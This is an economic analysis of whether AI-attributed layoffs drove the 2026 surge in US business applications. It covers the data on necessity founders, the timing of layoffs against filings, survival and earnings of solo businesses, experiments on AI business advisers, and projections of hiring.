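| 2019 | 0.31% | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| 2020 | 0.38% | 69.8% | 30.2% |
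| 2025 | 0.36% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

About one in six new founders in 2025 was a necessity founder. That share was far below the level in 2020, when the pandemic put millions out of work, but above the level in 2019. Fairlie reports that the opportunity share fell between 2024 and 2025 for men, for women, and in every age group. The necessity share therefore rose, which fits the layoff explanation.

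Necessity founders, who had been out of work, also account for more of the growth since 2019 than their share suggests. Multiplying the columns gives 0.041% of adults becoming necessity founders each month in 2019 and 0.060% in 2025. That increase is a substantial part of the total rise in the rate of new founders, about two fifths, though opportunity founders contributed more.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of r. If about 180 million working-age adults don't own a business and about 7 million people are unemployed, a monthly rate of 0.060% means about 108,000 necessity founders a month, or 1.5% of the unemployed. At that rate, someone out of work for three months would have a nearly 5% chance of starting a business, and someone out of work for six months would have about a 9% chance.

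An r between 5% and 10% is therefore reasonable for people who become unemployed. At that rate, the AI-attributed cuts of January to September would have led to between 6,000 and 12,000 new businesses, or 1% to 2% of the rise in applications. The estimate has errors in both directions. It leaves out laid-off people who started a business without looking for a job first, and those who worked on one only a few hours a week. It includes unemployed people who had resigned or had just left education, and founders who never applied for an EIN.

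The Kauffman figures stop in 2025, before AI became the most cited reason for job cuts. The 2026 figures will help show whether the extra founders had been unemployed. Suppose the number of new founders rises 15%, in line with applications. If all the extra founders had been unemployed, the necessity share would rise from 16.7% to about 28%, nearly as high as in 2020. If the share stays near 17%, most of them had not been unemployed.

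A different measure does not show people who lost jobs moving into full-time self-employment. People who own a business and work in it full-time have stayed at about 6.1% of working Americans during the surge, according to *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026). If the 640,000 extra applications had each produced one more full-time owner, the share would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points. Business closures could hide some new owners, but many applications probably come from people like Wink's hypothetical home health aide, who keeps her $20-an-hour agency job and gets a tax number to take private clients at weekends.

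### July's few layoffs and many filings

In July 2026, business applications reached their highest level of the year, while employers announced 33,429 job cuts, the fewest in any month for two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey report, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), described July's 1.7 million layoffs as little changed.

A supporter of the layoff explanation can reply that people file some time after an employer announces cuts. US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and workers may then take time to decide what to do. On this view, the right comparison for July's applications is May, when employers announced 97,006 cuts, the most since January.

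If a two-month delay explains July, it should work for other months as well.

| Cuts announced in 2026 | All cuts | AI-attributed cuts | Applications two months later | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 6,152 (average with February) | 493,792 | -0.5% |
| February | 48,307 | 6,152 (average with January) | 506,807 | +2.6% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 528,929 | +4.4% |
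| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 535,690 | +1.3% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 575,501 | +7.4% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | about 532,300 | -7.5% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 534,947 | +0.5% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 501,609 | -6.0% |

January had more announced cuts than May, yet applications two months later, in March, were the lowest of any month from January to October. February had less than half as many cuts as January, and applications rose in April. Across the eight pairs of months, the correlation between all announced cuts and applications two months later is 0.12, which is close to zero. Without the May and July pair it is -0.43, meaning that more cuts went with fewer applications. Because removing one pair reverses the correlation, it provides very little evidence about cause.

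The two largest spikes in announced job cuts in 2025 don't support the reply, because FRED data show that applications fell two months after each. Employers announced 275,240 cuts in March, and applications slipped from 451,009 in April to 449,117 in May. Employers announced 153,074 cuts in October, and applications fell by 7.7% in December.

Both months are imperfect tests. Federal agencies made most of the cuts in early 2025 and later cancelled some of them. Dismissed civil servants may also be less likely to start businesses than dismissed programmers. In December, retail applications fell sharply, and the IRS's online form was down for the last two days of the month. Outside retail, applications fell by only about 12,000, which the outage alone could explain. These months show that large announced cuts don't reliably produce a visible rise in filings two months later, but a smaller effect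 is still possible.

### A closer match with AI-attributed cuts

The AI-attributed column fits much better. From March to August, the correlation between AI-attributed cuts and applications two months later is 0.95. Applications peaked two months after AI-attributed cuts did, and were lowest two months after August, when employers attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI. Employers also attributed few cuts to AI in January and February, and two weak months for applications followed. This is the best evidence in the monthly data for the October claim.

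There are good reasons not to trust this match, though. It depends on a two-month delay. For the same six months of cuts, the correlation is -0.2 with no delay and about zero with a one-month delay. With a three-month delay it is 0.3, based on the five months that have figures. Anyone who tries several delays on six data points has a fair chance of finding one that fits by luck. Most of the match also comes from the extremes of May and August, and without those two months the correlation drops to 0.2.

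The sizes don't match either. Over these months, each additional AI-attributed job cut was associated with about 1.9 additional business applications. Laid-off workers can't have filed most of those unless nearly every one of them started about two businesses. If the cuts did cause the changes in applications, people who kept their jobs must have accounted for most of the effect.

Fear of layoffs could produce a rise in filings of that size, but it doesn't explain the two-month delay very well. A worker frightened by a layoff at another company has no notice period to serve and could apply for an EIN the same day. People who have lost their jobs have a reason to wait two months, but there are too few of them to account for the rise.

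The time between losing a job and starting a company also varies among individual founders. Agnes Kim formed her skincare company four months before Microsoft cut her job, and Donald King launched his agency less than two months after leaving PwC. If founders start companies anywhere from four months before a job loss to nine months after it, a wave of layoffs would raise filings slightly over about a year, and monthly comparisons would miss the increase. The lack of a month-to-month match is therefore only weak evidence against the layoff explanation.

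New figures will soon show whether the two-month pattern holds outside the months in which it was found. Employers attributed few cuts to AI in September and October, but many more in November. If the pattern holds, applications should be around 510,000 in November and 505,000 in December, then rise to about 540,000 in January 2027. A fall in January would suggest that the summer match was a coincidence.

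October data lend some support to the idea that people start businesses when jobs are hard to find, which is another part of the layoff explanation. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that the job openings rate rose to 4.6% that month, its highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services. Business applications fell 6% in the same month. But the hiring and layoff rates held steady, so not many people can have moved into those openings yet.

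### Industries and states

Layoffs and filings match best in the information sector, which includes software publishers, media and telecommunications. YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate* (2026) shows that employers in the sector laid off 2.5% of their workers in January 2026 and 2.0% in February, compared with 1.1% in February 2025. Applications for new information businesses rose from roughly 10,000 a month in the second half of 2025 to 12,999 in June 2026, according to FRED.

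If the sector has about 2.8 million employees, February's higher layoff rate meant about 25,000 more layoffs than a year earlier. About one in eight of those laid off would have had to apply to start an information business to account for 3,000 more applications a month. That share is slightly above the range for r estimated from the Kauffman figures, but not implausible.

However, applicants describe the business they plan to start, which may be in a different industry from their old job. A laid-off software engineer who becomes a consultant may appear under professional services, and most of LegalZoom's respondents wanted to change industry. The Bureau's switch to newer industry codes in January could also explain some of the increase. In any case, an increase of 3,000 applications a month is only about 4% of the average monthly rise of 71,000 across all industries.

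Regional data give the layoff explanation less support. Challenger, Gray & Christmas lists cuts by where the layoff happened or where the employer has its headquarters. With states grouped into the Census Bureau's regions, the West had 33% of the cuts announced between January and July 2026, and the South had 34%. In June, the West had 25% of business applications and the South had 44%, according to the Census Bureau. But the South may have had more than its share of applications for years, so growth in applications by state is a better test than totals.

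Missouri had the fastest annual growth in state business formation filings in September, EconoTimes reported. Employers had announced only 2,834 job cuts there by the end of July, fewer than in the same months of 2025 and about 0.6% of the national total. Over the same period, announced cuts rose by about half in Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, and almost tripled in Michigan. If local layoffs were the main reason people registered companies, Washington and Michigan would be more likely than Missouri to lead in filing growth.

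This comparison is also imperfect because state filings include companies whose owners live elsewhere, and a layoff listed at a headquarters may affect staff in several states. Missouri's large wave of cuts, 10,362 according to Blumenfeld, came in November, after its filings had surged.

### Records that could connect a layoff to a filing

Form SS-4 asks for the responsible person's Social Security or taxpayer number, so the IRS has half of the evidence needed to determine whether laid-off workers are filing the new applications. The Census Bureau doesn't receive that number, so its monthly count can't show who applied or where they used to work.

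State agencies hold the other half of the data, because employers report each worker's pay to them every quarter and people who lose their jobs apply to them for unemployment benefits. A researcher with access to both sets of records could match a business applicant's number to a recent benefit claim or a sudden stop in wages. This would give r directly, as well as the usual delay between a layoff and a filing. Adding the employer's name would show whether the worker came from a company that had blamed AI for layoffs.

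The wage records would also help test whether fear of layoffs led people to file. They could show whether employees who still had jobs filed more often after their employer, or a rival, announced AI-attributed cuts. If filings rose among employees of those companies but not among similar workers elsewhere, that would be evidence of fear, because cheaper tools alone would not produce that difference.

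Without that match, researchers could still get more from the Current Population Survey, because it asks unemployed people whether they lost or left their last job. The survey gives Fairlie more than half a million observations a year, but at 2025 rates only about 300 of them would be necessity founders, or about 25 a month across all industries. Those numbers are large enough to follow a yearly trend but too small to show whether a wave of technology layoffs in May led to new businesses in July.

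## How businesses started after a layoff fare

It is too early to know how most people who lost a job in 2026 and started a business will do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures survival from March to March, so businesses that hire their first worker after March 2026 won't have a one-year survival rate until March 2028, or a five-year rate until March 2032. The Census Bureau's newest count of solo businesses covers 2023. The best evidence therefore comes from people who started businesses after earlier layoffs or in weak job markets, and from experiments on whether AI helps business owners.

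### Survival rates for businesses with employees

Fairlie reports that in 2025, 77.9% of new workplaces with employees were still active after a year, slightly below the 79.4% in 2019. Axios (2025) put the national five-year survival rate at 51.6% for businesses that opened in the year ending March 2019. About a third survive ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024).

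Businesses are most likely to close in their first year. Among those that opened in the year ending March 2019, 21% closed within a year. In each of the next four years, which included the pandemic, about 10% of the surviving businesses closed.

New businesses are less likely to survive in a weak economy. The one-year survival rate fell to 75.2% in 2009, during the Great Recession. Survival rates also vary by state. Axios listed Washington as the state with the lowest five-year rate, 41.1%. Missouri, which led in filing growth in September, was next at 43.2%.

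None of these rates covers solo businesses. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) explains that a business's age in this data starts with the first quarter in which it has employees. Agnes Kim's skincare company will enter the figures only if she hires someone. A consultant who works alone for a year and closes after running out of money is never counted as a failure.

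Solo businesses might do worse than these rates, because a business that can pay a wage has usually found some customers. But they might appear to do better, because a one-person consultancy costs almost nothing to keep open and can last for years without supporting its owner.

One of Fairlie's notes suggests that some new businesses last less than a year. His yearly rate of new founders, who include people working alone, is only about six to eight times the monthly rate, rather than 12 times, because the same person can start and leave a business more than once in a year. That implies that between a third and a half of monthly starts come from people who had already started a business that year, though some are probably freelancers between contracts.

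### What solo businesses take in and what their owners keep

The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30.4 million solo businesses in 2023, with nearly $1.8 trillion in receipts, or about $59,000 each. That average isn't comparable to a salary, because receipts are what a business takes in before expenses, as the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) explains. The count also leaves out most businesses that took in less than $1,000, and a solo business isn't necessarily its owner's main source of income.

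Tax returns show how much owners keep. In *Sole Proprietorship Returns, Tax Year 2022* (Dungan and Snyder, 2025), the IRS reports on 31.0 million people who ran unincorporated businesses, some of them with employees. Owners of single-person LLCs usually file the same way. Together they took in $2.08 trillion and kept $411 billion, or 19.7 cents of each dollar, the lowest share since 1990. Dividing the totals by the number of returns gives these averages:

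| Sector, 2022 | Average receipts | Average profit | Average profit if receipts were $100,000 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm sectors | $67,200 | $13,300 | $4,500 |
| Professional services | $63,300 | $25,900 | $6,600 |
| Construction | $113,700 | $16,300 | $7,900 |
| Administrative and support | $37,500 | $9,300 | $5,300 |
| Transportation and warehousing | $53,700 | $5,900 | $2,900 |
| Retail trade | $88,200 | $5,500 | a loss of about $500 |

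Professional services, the sector that most laid-off consultants and programmers would join, had the highest average profit in the table. That profit was still less than 40% of the $68,300 that Esposito and Zhang give for the average payroll job.

Earnings in that sector also vary widely around the average. 87% of owners had receipts of $100,000 or less and made about $6,600 on average, while the other 13% made about $155,000. A laid-off consultant in the top group may match her old salary, but most owners earn far less.

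Many of the small earners in these figures have a job and consult for a few weekends a year, so a full-time founder should make more than $6,600. Because tax returns don't record hours, they can't show how much more.

Caution seems most justified in retail. Owners with receipts of $100,000 or less lost money as a group. The Census Bureau also reports that the number of solo retail businesses fell 8.4% between 2021 and 2022, to 2.17 million, while people were filing roughly 78,000 retail applications a month. Some of those applicants hired staff and so were no longer counted as solo businesses. Many others probably never sold much, or replaced sellers who had given up.

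Across all sectors, the number of solo businesses grew by about 616,000 between 2022 and 2023, while people filed 5.48 million business applications in 2023, or about nine for each additional solo business. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a solo owner can operate without an EIN and many new businesses replace old ones. Still, the size of the gap suggests that filings are a poor count of new livelihoods.

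### Founders after mass layoffs in Canada

To find out whether a layoff makes a founder less likely to succeed, researchers need to compare founders who are otherwise alike. *Aiming Low* (d'Astous, Garané and Scholnick, 2025) does this with tax records covering every Canadian taxpayer and business from 2001 to 2021.

The study covers workers who lost their jobs between 2007 and 2015, after at least three years in them, when their employer laid off at least 30% of its workforce, and at least five people, within a year. Canadian employers must report whether each departing worker quit or lost the job, so people who chose to leave a struggling company weren't counted as laid off.

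The researchers then matched each laid-off founder with someone who had started a business in the same industry and year without going through a mass layoff. The pairs were similar in age, earlier pay, time with their employer, and the employer's age and size. The results, in Canadian dollars, depended on the type of business:

| Laid-off founders compared with matched founders, yearly average over years one to five | Incorporated businesses | Unincorporated businesses |
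|---|---|---|
| Sales or revenue | $63,625 lower | $22,193 lower |
| Gross profit | $29,979 lower | $2,318 higher |

Laid-off founders who incorporated had smaller and less profitable companies than their matched counterparts, with about $200,000 less in assets on average over five years. Those who did not incorporate had lower revenue than their counterparts, but their expenses were lower by a larger amount, so they made slightly more profit.

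d'Astous and colleagues argue that incorporated companies need money, skills and contacts that someone who has just lost a job often lacks. A simple business needs less of all three, and an owner with no other income has a strong reason to make it pay. Other founders may care more about being their own boss.

The laid-off founders' extra $2,318 in profit may also partly reflect longer working hours rather than better or more determined owners. Many founders in the comparison group may have kept their jobs and run a business on the side, while the laid-off founders could work on theirs all week.

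The gain was also small compared with the pay lost after a layoff. Laid-off workers' pay from employment fell by about $15,000 on average and was still below its old level six years later, so a founder can do better than similar founders and still be much poorer than before the layoff.

Many of the businesses were more than a stopgap between jobs. Six years after the layoff, the gap in company ownership between laid-off workers and similar workers who kept their jobs was still widening. But the founders include people who started a business as late as the sixth year, and some of them had probably found another job and then left it by choice.

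The US businesses most like the successful Canadian group are probably one-person consultancies and trades, including those set up as LLCs. A single-owner LLC gives legal protection but needs much less money and organisation than a larger company. The Canadian results seem to depend on the size of the business rather than its legal form.

### Graduates who entered a weak job market

Evidence from US graduates is more encouraging. *Forced Entrepreneurs* (Hacamo and Kleiner, 2022) uses the employment histories of 640,000 US workers to compare people who finished college when unemployment was high with people who finished when it was low. Students can't easily choose the state of the economy when they graduate, so the two groups should otherwise be fairly similar.

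Graduates who faced high unemployment were more likely to become founders. Their firms were more likely to survive, innovate and attract venture capital than those of voluntary founders. An earlier draft, *Forced Entrepreneurs* (Hacamo and Kleiner, 2020), concluded more cautiously that founders pushed by a recession were "equal to or more capable" than others.

New graduates are often used to living cheaply and haven't spent 20 years learning skills that one employer needed, unlike a 45-year-old with a mortgage who has just lost a management job. Raising venture capital is also a poor measure of success for a bookkeeper who wants to replace a salary.

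Hou and colleagues (2025) found that a higher risk of unemployment can lead employees to start businesses without harming the businesses' performance, according to d'Astous and colleagues.

### Why skill, selection and savings change the results

A weak job market can raise the average quality of new businesses even if it makes founders worse off. Suppose a programmer could earn $120,000 in a job or $90,000 from her own business, while a shop assistant could earn $35,000 in a job or $40,000 from his own. When jobs are plentiful, only the shop assistant starts a business.

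Now suppose the programmer loses her job and the best one she can find pays $70,000, so she starts the business instead. It earns more than twice as much as the shop assistant's, so she looks like the more successful founder, even though she started it out of necessity and the shop assistant did so by choice. But she is $30,000 a year worse off than before the layoff.

Hacamo and Kleiner similarly explain their results by arguing that bad job markets disproportionately affect high earners, who start more successful firms. In a survey for the 2020 draft, they also found that labour shocks encourage cautious people to become founders when they would presumably have taken a secure job if they could.

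The Canadian comparison matched founders with similar earlier pay, which removes much of this selection and may be one reason its results are less favourable to laid-off founders. D'Astous and colleagues also point out that some research on successful forced founders covers people with unusual advantages, such as graduates of elite colleges and highly paid staff who left employers in financial trouble.

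The success of businesses started after layoffs in 2026 will depend a lot on whom employers lay off. If AI-attributed cuts remove experienced engineers with many industry contacts, the businesses those engineers start may do well. But Gupta and colleagues found that startups exposed to AI had cut mainly junior staff, who have fewer contacts and less expertise to sell.

The Canadian researchers found, however, that laid-off workers' seniority, measured by their earnings relative to colleagues, didn't predict how their businesses performed. But among people who started incorporated companies, those who had worked with more current or former business owners performed significantly better.

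Savings matter because new businesses often lose money before they make any. *The Effect of Personal Financing Disruptions on Entrepreneurship* (Hanspal, 2016) studied business owners whose banks failed after the financial crisis and owners who lost money on bank shares. Losses on the shares strongly reduced business survival, especially for young firms, even though the businesses had not caused the losses. A long period without pay could harm a laid-off founder's business in the same way.

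When France changed its unemployment benefits to cover some of the risk of starting a business, many more unemployed people started one. The new firms were smaller at first, but *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) found that their survival, productivity and employment growth were similar to those of firms founded before the reform.

That result suggests that making it easier to start a business doesn't necessarily bring in weaker founders. In France, fear of losing an income seems to have been keeping people from starting businesses even though their ideas were about as good as everyone else's. Most US states expect people on unemployment benefits to look for a job, so a laid-off American who works full-time on a new business may have to give up those benefits.

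### The cost of a failed attempt

The laid-off manager in the earlier example gave up only one month's pay, or $8,000, by spending six months trying to start a business when a similar job would have taken five months to find. That assumed the attempt would succeed. If it fails, she still has to spend five months looking for work, so her next salary arrives after 11 months instead of five and the attempt costs her six months' pay, or $48,000.

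When hiring is slow, a laid-off worker gives up little pay by starting a business that succeeds, but if it fails, she will have a harder time finding a job. She can reduce that risk by applying for jobs while she builds the business, though this leaves less time for customers.

Health insurance adds to the cost, because many Americans get theirs through an employer. A federal law called COBRA lets many people keep their old employer's plan for up to 18 months, but they usually pay the full premium, including the part their employer used to cover. If the premium is $700 a month, six more months without a job add $4,200. With the $5,500 first-year budget from the earlier example, her total loss is $57,700, minus anything the business earned. Someone with insurance through a spouse would lose less.

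These losses often come out of long-term savings. d'Astous and colleagues report that the share of laid-off workers in Canada who withdrew money from their retirement accounts rose by about five percentage points. That figure covers all laid-off workers, most of whom didn't start businesses. A founder who spends her savings on equipment or advertising has less to live on if she then has to look for a job.

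Lower pay after a failed business may be at least partly due to the layoff, because laid-off workers' pay tends to stay low for years even if they never start a business. Suppose the manager goes back to a job that pays $7,000 a month, $1,000 less than before. The fair comparison is with a similar manager who started looking for work straight away. If that manager also ended up on $7,000, the failed business had no lasting effect on pay.

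A failed founder may also gain from the attempt, because she has had to find customers, set prices and manage cash, and some employers value that experience. Her new colleagues may benefit too if they later start companies, given how much former colleagues' experience helped the Canadian founders.

### Whether AI advice helps owners

AI makes some parts of starting a business cheaper, but it may not help the business succeed. Researchers can test whether it does by giving AI to some owners and not to others.

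*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports an early experiment of this kind in Kenya. The researchers followed 640 business owners for five months and randomly chose which of them got an AI business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works.

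The AI adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit, but that average is misleading. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version of the study, reports that owners who were already struggling did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while stronger owners may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were equal in size, the average gain would be only about 2.5%, which is easy to miss in businesses whose sales vary from month to month.

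There is good evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently. The estimated 15% gain for stronger owners is less certain because each subgroup contains fewer people.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different suggestions. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) says the weaker owners acted on generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgment to reject it. For example, a café with a 10% profit margin could lose all its profit by following a standard suggestion to cut prices by 10%, unless the discount brought in many more customers.

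First-time founders can't easily tell which group they would be in. The Kenyan owners already had businesses, so the researchers could see who was doing well before the experiment began. A laid-off marketing manager who opens a bakery may have excellent judgment about advertising but very little about ovens, rent or staff schedules.

GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models founders were using by late 2026. Better models should give fewer bad suggestions, which could help the weakest owners most. But they will still lack some information about a business unless its owner supplies it, and the owner has to decide what to do.

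### An experiment with startups that all had AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 515 high-growth startups around the world, which tested whether knowing where to use AI helps founders. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup got access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI. The rest attended workshops on general business practice.

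The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. One startup built an AI system to sort projects, check them against regulations and price its bids. Without hiring technical staff, the startup earned its first $40,000 from four customers during the ten-week programme.

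Both groups had AI, so the 1.9 figure reflects the effect on revenue of learning how other companies use AI, not the effect of having it. If a few case studies can make that much difference, many founders who already pay for AI tools may be getting only a small part of the benefit.

The gains in revenue were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup didn't necessarily double its sales. If 90 of every 100 startups earned $1,000 each with or without the case studies, and the top ten earned $27,100 each instead of $10,000, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high even though nine out of ten founders gained nothing. The real pattern was less extreme, since more firms won paying customers, but the average is still a poor guide to how much an ordinary founder gained.

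The startups with the case studies also wanted 39.5% less outside investment. This may be more relevant to people with few savings, because a founder who can grow without investors has one less obstacle after a layoff. But these were high-growth startups that had joined a training programme, and their goals were quite different from those of a laid-off accountant who wants 15 steady clients. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether the startups will survive.

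In both experiments, the largest gains went to businesses that were already doing well or that ended up near the top. AI may therefore make founders' earnings more unequal, with a few earning far more than they could have without it and many earning about the same or less. That would fit the tax returns, in which a small group of owners already makes most of the profit.

### More rivals with the same tools

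An experiment gives an advantage to a few hundred businesses while most of their competitors go on as before. If every founder gets the same tools, part of that advantage should disappear because customers will compare more sellers and prices will fall.

Suppose 100 bookkeepers serve 1,000 small firms in a city and charge each one $3,000 a year. Each bookkeeper has ten clients and takes in $30,000. AI then makes the work faster, 50 laid-off accountants start competing businesses, and the price drops to $2,400. If the number of clients stays at 1,000, each of the 150 bookkeepers now takes in an average of $16,000. To average $30,000 again, they would need 1,875 clients in total.

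Lower prices might bring in some of those clients, because some small firms couldn't afford a bookkeeper at $3,000. But AI could also take clients away. The consultant in the earlier first-year budget saved $8,700 on outside help, and much of that money would have gone to other small businesses. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, one startup in the experiment used a series of AI modules to replace the work of a dispatcher, a scheduler, a bookkeeper and debt collectors, which would have left freelancers offering those services with one fewer potential customer.

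Ride-hailing is a good example of what can happen when technology makes a trade much easier to enter. Apps such as Uber let people with a car find passengers without a taxi licence or a dispatcher. IRS figures from Dungan and Snyder show how quickly the number of self-employed taxi, limousine and ride-hailing drivers grew:

| Year | Tax returns | Total profit | Average receipts | Average profit |
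|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 230,481 | $2.4 billion | $36,400 | $10,300 |
| 2019 | 1,363,610 | $5.0 billion | $24,700 | $3,700 |

Total profit more than doubled, so the apps created new business. But the number of drivers rose almost sixfold, and the average driver's profit fell by 64%. Many new drivers worked only a few hours a week, so full-time drivers' earnings may have fallen by much less.

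Drivers face severe price competition because passengers rarely care which one turns up. A consultant who knows how to get a particular medical device approved has far fewer rivals, even if all of them use the same AI tools. Crowding should do the most harm to people who sell standard work such as simple websites, product descriptions and routine accounts.

New businesses also seem to take work from old ones. Hombert and colleagues found that after the French reform, existing firms lost almost one job for each job in a new firm. In the US, according to the Census Bureau (2025), solo businesses' receipts fell from 6.8% of the economy in 2022 to 6.4% in 2023, although their number rose by 2.1%. That drop came too early to be much evidence about AI's effects, but it shows that solo businesses can become more numerous without earning a larger share of customers' money.

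The early evidence on AI and crowding is mixed. In the University of Chicago dissertation, new firms survived better, which is the opposite of what severe crowding would produce, but the many neglected products on Product Hunt are more consistent with crowding. Neither result covers 2026, when filings rose further and AI could do much more of a freelancer's work.

People who lose their jobs because of AI may face the worst of the competition if they keep selling the same skill. A copywriter whose employer replaced her with a chatbot will be selling to clients who have the same chatbot. Founders who change industry, as most of LegalZoom's respondents planned to, may avoid this problem. But they would have less experience in their new industry, and the Kenyan results suggest that AI advice is a poor substitute for experience.

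## Whether the new businesses hire people

A founder can earn a living for years without employing anyone, so a new business may support one laid-off worker without creating a job for another. *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau expects 27,867 of the 501,609 applications Americans filed in October 2026 to lead to businesses with employees within four quarters. The table shows this projection per 1,000 applications.

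| Group | Out of 1,000 October applications |
|---|---|
| High-propensity applications | 288 |
| Applications that gave a date for the first wages | 68 |
| Projected to become employers within four quarters | 56 |
| Projected to become employers within eight quarters, at June's rate | 77 |

The 56 projected employers and the 68 applicants who gave a wage date only partly overlap, because some applicants who give a date never hire and some who leave it blank do. Even if every projected employer came from the high-propensity group, only 19% of that group would have a payroll within a year. These applicants are only more likely to hire than other applicants, though press reports often describe them as "likely to hire".

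At these rates, about 923 of the 1,000 would still have no payroll after two years. Some of those businesses will operate with only their owner, some will hire later, and others will never open. The projected employers include some one-person companies, because a consultant who incorporates and pays herself a salary counts as an employer.

### Fewer applicants with a date for the first wages

The next table gives monthly averages from two Census Bureau series, *Business Applications with Planned Wages* and *High-Propensity Business Applications*. Both series leave out internet sellers throughout, so the January 2026 change of definition doesn't affect the comparison. The 2019 total is Duprey's average for 2018 and 2019.

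| Period | All applications | High-propensity | Planned-wages | Planned-wages per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 292,000 | 110,200 | 39,900 | 137 |
| 2022 | 423,000 | 143,200 | 48,500 | 115 |
| 2023 | 457,000 | 153,500 | 51,600 | 113 |
| 2024 | 434,000 | 142,400 | 46,000 | 106 |
| First quarter 2025 | 424,000 | 136,100 | 43,100 | 102 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 453,000 | 140,400 | 43,700 | 96 |
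| Third quarter 2025 | 486,000 | 140,900 | 40,500 | 83 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 510,000 | 139,300 | 37,300 | 73 |
| First quarter 2026 | 506,000 | 146,900 | 37,800 | 75 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 524,000 | 148,300 | 35,600 | 68 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 548,000 | 148,100 | 35,000 | 64 |
| October 2026 | 502,000 | 144,300 | 34,100 | 68 |

The pandemic surge brought in many people who planned to hire. Between 2019 and 2022, high-propensity applications rose 30% and planned-wages applications rose 21%. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, total monthly applications rose by about 123,000, but high-propensity applications accounted for only a tenth of that growth, and planned-wages applications fell 19%.

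Applications with planned wages began to fall before 2025. They averaged between 48,800 and 53,800 a month in each quarter of 2023, then about 46,000 a month in each quarter of 2024. October 2026 had fewer than any other month since the series began in July 2004, except March and April 2020, when the pandemic was closing businesses.

High-propensity applications were roughly flat during 2026. The first published figures were 145,918 in February, 149,714 in June and 144,314 in October. The 15.1% annual rise that Fortune reported for January came mostly from an unusually weak January 2025. The annual rise was 5.6% in February and 3.2% in October.

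AI might explain why fewer applicants plan to pay wages, but most of the decline happened faster than AI tools spread. Planned-wages applications fell 16% in two months, from 44,071 in July 2025 to 36,934 in September, while high-propensity applications hardly changed. Those two months accounted for nearly three quarters of the decline between July 2025 and October 2026. A change in how applicants filled in the form, or in how the IRS processed it, would fit the sudden drop better, although the Census Bureau has not announced one. High borrowing costs and weak demand could also have discouraged founders from planning to pay wages.

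The autumn decline in total applications also suggests that most of the applications that come and go from month to month are from people the Bureau doesn't expect to hire. In October, applications fell 6.0%, or by about 32,000, while projected employers fell only 1.8%, or by about 500. That is 16 projected employers lost for every 1,000 fewer applications, compared with 56 per 1,000 among all October applications.

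### How the projections could be wrong

The U.S. Census Bureau's model predicts hiring by new applicants based on what earlier applicants did. As of the June 2026 data release, the Bureau had no actual data on hiring within four quarters for anyone who applied after December 2022, one month after ChatGPT came out.

The U.S. Census Bureau adds newer payroll records once a year. If the present delay continues, the actual outcome for October 2026 applicants won't be available until around the end of 2029. The Bureau also revises its projections before then. It first projected 29,022 employers from September's applicants but, judging by the 1.8% fall in October, had cut this to about 28,400 a month later.

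AI could make the model too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose that 40% of planned-wages applicants hire within a year, along with 9% of other high-propensity applicants and 1.2% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but they produce about 56 employers per 1,000 October applications, as the Bureau projects:

- **Planned-wages applicants:** 68 applications lead to about 27 employers.
- **Other high-propensity applicants:** 220 applications lead to about 20 employers.
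- **Everyone else:** 712 applications lead to about 9 employers.

If AI lets founders in the first two groups delay a fifth of their first hires beyond the year, the total falls from 56 to about 46. If AI instead doubles the number of the remaining 712 that grow enough to need staff, the total rises to about 64. Because this last group is so large, even a small change in the share that hire would affect the total. Past hiring may also be a poorer guide for this group than for the others, since many of its members might not have started a business without AI.

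Nordqvist points out that comparing the four-quarter and eight-quarter results can help distinguish a delay in hiring from a decision never to hire. If AI only postpones the first hire, the four-quarter count should fall while the eight-quarter count stays about the same. Both figures are still projections for 2026 applicants, so the comparison can't yet show which is happening.

### Businesses that stay solo

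On the more pessimistic reading, most of the new businesses will replace some of their owners' lost pay but few of the jobs that employers cut. A laid-off copywriter who finds her own clients has an income again, but her old job is still gone, and she has no reason to hire an assistant if AI does that work.

A June report by the stock exchange operator Nasdaq (2026) attributes the recent rise in applications almost entirely to one-person businesses. In August, Nasdaq economist Michael Normyle told Praissman that solo applications, meaning all those outside the high-propensity series, were about 90,000 a month above their early 2025 level, up from 60,000 two months before. Census figures show a gain of about 111,000 in the third quarter of 2026 but only 69,000 in October, when solo applications still made up 89% of the increase in all applications.

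The "one-person" label is based on what applicants put on a form, and some of them will hire. Normyle noted that a solo owner can still hire someone after a few months or two years if the business does well. He also thought solo businesses could help people re-employ themselves in a recession, though he said there were no data on that yet.

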